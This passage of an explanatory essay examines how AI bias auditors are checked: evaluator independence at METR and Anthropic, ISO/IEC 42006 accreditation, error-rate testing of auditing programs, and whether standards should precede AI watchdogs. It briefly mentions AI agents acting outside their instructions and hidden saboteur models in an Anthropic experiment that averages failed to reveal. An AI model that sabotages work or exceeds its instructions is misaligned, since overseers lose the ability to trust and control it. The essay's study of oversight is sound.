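These terms are much better than those of an ordinary commissioned review. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before it was published. Readers of such a post can't tell what the evaluator would have written without that requirement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, addressed this problem by stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

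OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company invites outside experts to test its models to check its safety claims and guard against blind spots. How well they can do this for the public depends on the terms on which their findings are published. If a company could redact anything it considered confidential, rather than only categories agreed in advance, it could hide an unwelcome finding more easily than Anthropic could.

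Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

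Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR's right to publish still gives it some influence, since Anthropic would have to explain why it ended METR's access. That influence depends on public attention, and would be much weaker at a little-known software company.

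METR's team studies risks such as AI agents acting outside their instructions, not whether a hiring tool favours men, but a provider of hiring software could offer a bias auditor the same terms. If HireVue had agreed to let ORCAA publish its own summary and comment on any redaction, readers would not have had to rely on a press release.

### ISO/IEC 42006

An older way to check auditors is to have another body accredit them. Companies can have their procedures for managing AI certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on the subject. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue those certificates. It builds on the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, adding AI-specific rules on matters such as auditors' competence. A national accreditation body can check certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006.

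This arrangement partly addresses who checks the auditors, but the certificate covers how a company manages AI, not how a particular tool treats applicants. A company could follow its procedures and still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.4. Accrediting bias auditors in the same way would require additional rules on sampling, missing data and the choice of groups.

### Could software be accredited?

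The new laws are written for auditors who are people or organisations. California defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, and Illinois requires a lead auditor's signature. A registered firm could use a program to audit, though the program itself could not register. The firm would need evidence that the program's verdicts are right.

An auditing program that only counts selections and divides is easy to check. Another programmer can run the same data and compare the answers, and a formula gives the margin of error. An AI model that invents its own questions or judges the replies can make mistakes that no formula predicts, so somebody has to measure them.

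An examiner could build a set of systems with known gaps between groups, much as Hartmann and colleagues deliberately biased a comment filter. The program would audit each system without access to the size of its gap. The examiner would count how often it passed a system whose gap exceeded the tolerance, and how often it failed one whose gap did not. Both figures matter, because a program that failed every system would never miss a biased one but would also fail every compliant one.

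The number of biased test systems depends on the miss rate the examiner will accept. If the program catches every one, the number needed for 95% confidence that its miss rate is below m is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − m)

rounded up. To show a miss rate below 5%, the program must catch 59 biased systems out of 59. Below 1%, it must catch 299 out of 299. If it misses one system, the examiner needs 93 to support the 5% claim. Even a perfect score on the 56 models in *AuditBench* would have left room for a miss rate of about 5%, and those models shared only 14 behaviours, so they were not 56 separate challenges.

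The test systems would also have to include gaps close to the tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 points, a program that catches gaps of 20 may still miss gaps of 6. A program that detects sex discrimination in CV screening may do badly on age discrimination in lending, so each claim about what a program can detect needs its own test. The examiner should also repeat audits, because a provider could exploit a program that fails a tool one day and passes it the next. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has similarly argued that, for embedded evaluators, expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

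Even with accurate error rates for an auditing program, a buyer can't judge how far to trust its certificates without knowing how many tools on the market are biased. Suppose a program misses 5% of biased tools and wrongly fails 5% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 tools are biased, it will pass 10 of those and 760 of the rest, so about 1% of its certificates will be wrong. If 600 are biased, it will pass 30 of those and 380 of the rest, and about 7% will be wrong. Judging by what auditors told Groves and colleagues about hiring tools, the second case may be plausible.

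This examination would be harder to arrange for human auditors than for software. A program might complete 59 audits in a few days, while a firm that spends weeks on each one would need years. None of the new laws requires human auditors to measure their error rates, but people miss things too. New York City's staff did when they checked employers' published audits.

Accreditation would have to apply to a particular version of the auditing program and its instructions, and lapse when either changed. If an audit firm rents the underlying model from an AI company, the company might update it without telling the firm. The same company's model might also run the hiring tool being audited. California's ban on auditors examining their own work probably would not cover that case, because the audit firm would have built neither model.

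The Government Operations Agency could address both problems in its criteria for IVOs. Applicants must already submit the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use, so the agency could also ask for measured error rates and the name of any AI model they rely on.

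## Must human standards come before AI watchdogs?

An examiner can calculate an auditing program's error rate only after someone defines the right answers. For example, a program that passes a tool with a gap of 6 percentage points has made a mistake if the standard allows at most 5 points, but not if it allows 8. This suggests that people should agree on standards before they rely on AI watchdogs. Opponents reply that waiting for agreement also does harm.

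### The case for standards first

The argument has three premises:

1. An audit needs a criterion, because without one the auditor has only a measurement.
2. A criterion for bias is a value choice, which data alone can't settle.
3. If nobody with public authority makes that choice, the audited company or an auditor it pays will make it.

If all three are true, a watchdog without an agreed standard lets the company decide what counts as passing.

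The first premise follows from what an audit is, and the second follows from the conflict between fairness measures. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, also observes that AI standards depend on ideas such as freedom from harmful discrimination, and concludes that people outside the industry should help write those standards.

The third premise is a prediction about how companies behave, so it needs evidence. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* lists some of the choices left open when the term "audit" is undefined. The auditor may examine one of a vendor's models or a sample of many, analyse the company's data or accept its statistics, and publish everything or nothing. HireVue and pymetrics could therefore both advertise an audit, although pymetrics' audit went much deeper. Brookings suggests that under clear standards, HireVue's might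 have counted only as a case study or review.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes audit-washing, which means using an inadequate audit to make a questionable practice look acceptable. For example, when the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often makes the company hire an outside assessor, who checks the company against goals the company set itself. One such assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly, although Google had lost several court rulings during the same period, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

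Facebook's civil rights audit had a different weakness, which was that nobody had settled what the company would have to do if it did badly. The auditors were independent enough to publish a harsh 89-page report in 2020, which called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The company promised to adopt more of the proposals, though not all of them, and the German Marshall Fund found no mechanism that could have forced it to change.

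### A survey of 390 audit tools

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 AI audit tools, including software and documents such as checklists, and interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools. They sorted the tools by audit stage. Some tools belong to more than one stage, so the counts for each stage add up to more than 390.

| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
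|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards | Choose principles and methods | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use a company's model or data through a controlled channel | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without such a channel | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure or explain a system's behaviour | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present the findings | 2 |
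| Advocacy | Press for change afterwards | 13 |

Standards are the largest category, but auditors may still lack ones they can use. Of the 184 standards, 75 are statements of principle and similar documents, and another 41 are checklists or other self-assessments. Only 8% include any code or data, so a program could not run most of them. One auditor at a non-profit group worried that laws were adopting the language of auditing too readily and asked, "What are we auditing for?" Others wanted standards that were more specific to each use but also covered more than fairness.

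The survey therefore supports the first premise but makes the remedy less obvious. Auditors already have 184 general statements of principles but no agreement on which to follow, so another would add little. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) similarly reports that existing audit frameworks differ in scope, metrics and method.

The figures are limited because most of the tools are in English and come from Western organisations, and because the search ended in September 2023, before AI auditors such as Petri existed. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later workshop abstract based on more than 400 tools, still finds too narrow a focus on evaluation.

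### The case against waiting

Much of what people know about biased AI comes from measurements that no standard required. *Gender Shades* is the best-known example. Companies can also find faults this way. Amazon discovered that its CV-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but the public learned of this only a few years later, when Reuters reported it.

Such cases show that a watchdog can expose severe bias without an agreed standard. IBM's gap of 34 points between groups would have exceeded any limit that a reasonable person might defend, so nobody had to set a limit first. But a gap of 4 points could pass or fail depending on the limit, so a watchdog can't certify that a system's bias is acceptably small until a standard exists.

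Standards can also do harm if they are set too early. The four-fifths rule, for example, is still in use after almost 50 years despite its known flaws. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that a numerical limit on bias tends to become a target. If reducing bias costs money, companies have a reason to get as close to the limit as they can. A provider whose tool has a gap of 2 points might let it grow to 4.9 if the limit is 5. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) raises a similar worry about hard technical targets and notes that some financial audits have become "ceremonial". It recommends keeping a place for outside investigators who don't have to follow the official method.

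A demanding standard may also favour established companies. Suppose providers must show that the gap in selection rates between men and women is below 5 percentage points. For a fair tool that selects about half of applicants, a provider needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. A large company can find that many in last month's applications. A new company with records for 300 men and 300 women has a margin of error of 8 points, so it would fail even if the measured gap were zero. A well-meant rule could therefore keep a fairer product off the market.

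People continue to apply for jobs and loans while standards are being written. Late standards have already helped to delay the European rules for high-risk AI. In the United States, 11 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require outside audits of companies developing advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records that companies make at the time. If an employer deletes this year's rejected applications, auditors using a standard published in 2028 won't be able to examine them.

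But countries can set standards before there is international agreement. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that Malta's digital regulator wrote national standards because the international ones then available had no detailed objectives for AI and did not provide for continuous monitoring. The regulator planned to adopt international standards once they were adequate. Buyers can also act before legislators do. Brundage and colleagues suggest that pressure from customers, investors and insurers could serve as a stopgap. For instance, an employer might refuse to buy a hiring tool whose provider won't meet a draft standard.

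Brookings offers criteria that such a buyer could use now. The company should pay the auditor before seeing the results, and the two should have no other financial relationship. The auditor should test a representative sample of the vendor's models, look for signs that the company has manipulated the data, and report actual figures instead of only saying that the tool meets a legal threshold. These rules would make an audit harder to rig, but they don't set a maximum acceptable gap.

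### What happened with company accounts

Both sides can appeal to financial auditing. Farley and Lansang (2025) use it to argue that governments should require AI audits by professionals who follow established standards under public oversight. But finance developed these elements slowly and in a different order.

English law first required audits of company accounts in the mid-19th century, to protect shareholders from misconduct by directors. At the time, auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or established training, according to the German Marshall Fund. American accountants began to organise around 1900. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which together required public companies to have their financial statements audited.

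The 1934 Act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can set accounting rules for those companies but has mostly left the work to private bodies. Since 1973 that body has been the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Public inspection of the auditors came only after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

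Audits therefore came decades before common rules, and the rules came decades before inspectors. This is evidence that auditing can begin before the standards are complete. But it isn't a reason to repeat the sequence, because Congress made the main changes only after investors had lost a great deal of money. Rules and inspections don't prevent every failure, either. Ernst & Young drew heavy criticism for missing an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard, a German payments company.

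Sources also disagree about how much the PCAOB has helped. *Outsider Oversight* cites its record in support of a similar board for AI, which could make companies change auditors regularly, discipline bad auditors, and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Brookings argues that the PCAOB has made little use of its powers and that its effect on the market is uncertain. New York City's passive enforcement of its hiring law suggests that the concern about unused powers applies to AI oversight too.

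The comparison with AI fails in several ways:

- **Who loses.** Shareholders lose money when an auditor misses a fraud, so they want strict auditors. A company can discriminate for years and stay profitable, and the people it rejects may never find out.
- **Who pays for mistakes.** Investors and creditors can sue a negligent financial auditor. Brookings notes that if an auditor cleared a hiring tool and a court later found it discriminatory, the auditor would not share the liability unless a contract said so.
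- **What the auditor checks.** Wirecard either had the missing money or it didn't. Accounting also involves judgement, for example over how quickly a machine loses value, but nobody's right to equal treatment depends on the convention chosen.
- **How fast the subject changes.** A company closes its accounts once a year, while an AI provider may replace its model several times in the same period.

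Financial auditors also don't certify that a company is a good one. Manheim and colleagues point out that a firm with more debts than assets can still pass its audit if its accounts report this correctly. An AI audit could work the same way. The auditor would confirm, for example, that a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, and leave regulators and the public to decide whether that is acceptable. People would still need to agree beforehand on which groups to compare and what to measure, but not on how large a gap to tolerate. New York's law comes close to this model, but a correct figure helps only if somebody can act on it.

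### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that keeps revising AI auditing methods as systems change, as a middle course between waiting for standards and doing without them. They argue that fixed standards go out of date within a year or so, and that having many competing standards makes it unclear which to follow. The 2024 preprint of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* called the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful". The published version directs this criticism at current approaches instead. That position is easier to defend because a board would also have to create standards.

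They would model an AI board on bodies that answer new questions as they come up. FASB issues guidance when companies meet new accounting problems, and the US workplace safety agency writes letters explaining how its rules apply to unfamiliar cases. The board would work mainly from principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, and add detailed rules that it could change. It would set some checks for all AI systems, others for how companies manage them, and stricter ones for risky uses. Software that designs dental implants, for example, would face a higher standard than software that designs car parts.

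The board would also tell auditors to report faults that the company has already fixed. Suppose an auditor finds a gap of 9 points in a hiring tool, and the provider reduces it to 3 before the audit ends. Under the usual practice, the public might see only the 3-point gap. Manheim and colleagues would publish both figures, because a company that needed an auditor to find the first gap may miss the next one.

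The proposal has some weaknesses. Manheim and colleagues warn that companies may capture the process, but they also say the board needs those companies' support. They leave the board's funding, structure and powers to a coalition of developers, auditors, regulators and international agencies, and don't settle whether the board would accredit auditors or only publish guidance. Brundage and colleagues are more specific about a comparable institution, which would accredit auditors, withdraw credentials and fine firms for serious violations. It might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

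Manheim and colleagues also seem inconsistent about who should set the requirements. In one place they say audits should establish facts and leave the requirements to lawmakers. In another, they say standards groups should define tests that a model must pass before its developer can continue developing or release it. The second approach would let an unelected board decide how much bias is acceptable.

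Manheim and colleagues cite accounting research that found that auditing was better under principles than under detailed rules. But a principle such as "choose a suitable fairness measure and explain why" leaves the choice to the provider, much as the European draft does.

Their argument about the speed of change is strongest for testing methods. They note that in less than a year ChatGPT moved through several models and gained the ability to handle images, which would make many tests obsolete. But an auditor compares the selection rates of men and women in the same way whichever model the tool uses, and the reasons for treating them fairly don't change with a new release.

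### What to settle first and what to learn by testing

People can therefore settle some questions before a watchdog certifies anything and answer others by running it.

| Matter | What people must settle before certification | What running the watchdog can teach them |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Whom the standard protects | Which combinations of traits have the largest gaps |
| Measure | What should be equal | Which data are missing or unreliable |
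| Tolerance | The largest acceptable gap | How large the gaps are in tools already on sale |
| Access | What the provider must let the auditor see | Which faults queries usually miss |
| Consequence | What happens after a failure | Which repairs work, and for how long |

Test methods belong almost entirely in the last column. Researchers had to run tests to learn that adding a company's details to a prompt changed how language models treated applicants, and that averages hid most of the saboteurs in Anthropic's experiment.

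The sample size an audit needs depends on both the tolerance a regulator sets and the share of applicants that tools select. Suppose a regulator sets a provisional tolerance of 5 percentage points and assumes that hiring tools select about half of qualified applicants. It asks for 1,570 people in each group, which gives a fair tool an 80% chance of passing. If a trial then shows that most tools select only about 10%, about 560 people in each group would be enough for the same chance of passing, because selection rates vary less at random at that level.

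The trial would also make a mistake in the tolerance easier to see. A tool that selected 10% of qualified men and 6% of qualified women would be within the 5-point limit, although its impact ratio would be only 0.6. The regulator would have good reason to lower the limit or to replace the gap with a ratio.

So even the value choices can be provisional, as long as a public authority revises them between audits and the provider can't change them after seeing its own result.

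One practitioner at a large technology company, interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues, suggested writing such rules at three levels. The "must" level would state the legal minimum in non-technical language, "should" would give precise and feasible ways to comply, and "could" would describe best practice. For a hiring tool, a legislature or regulator could set the groups, measure, tolerance, access and consequences at the "must" level. A standing board could then revise the sample sizes and test methods at the "should" level every year without reopening the question of whom the law protects.
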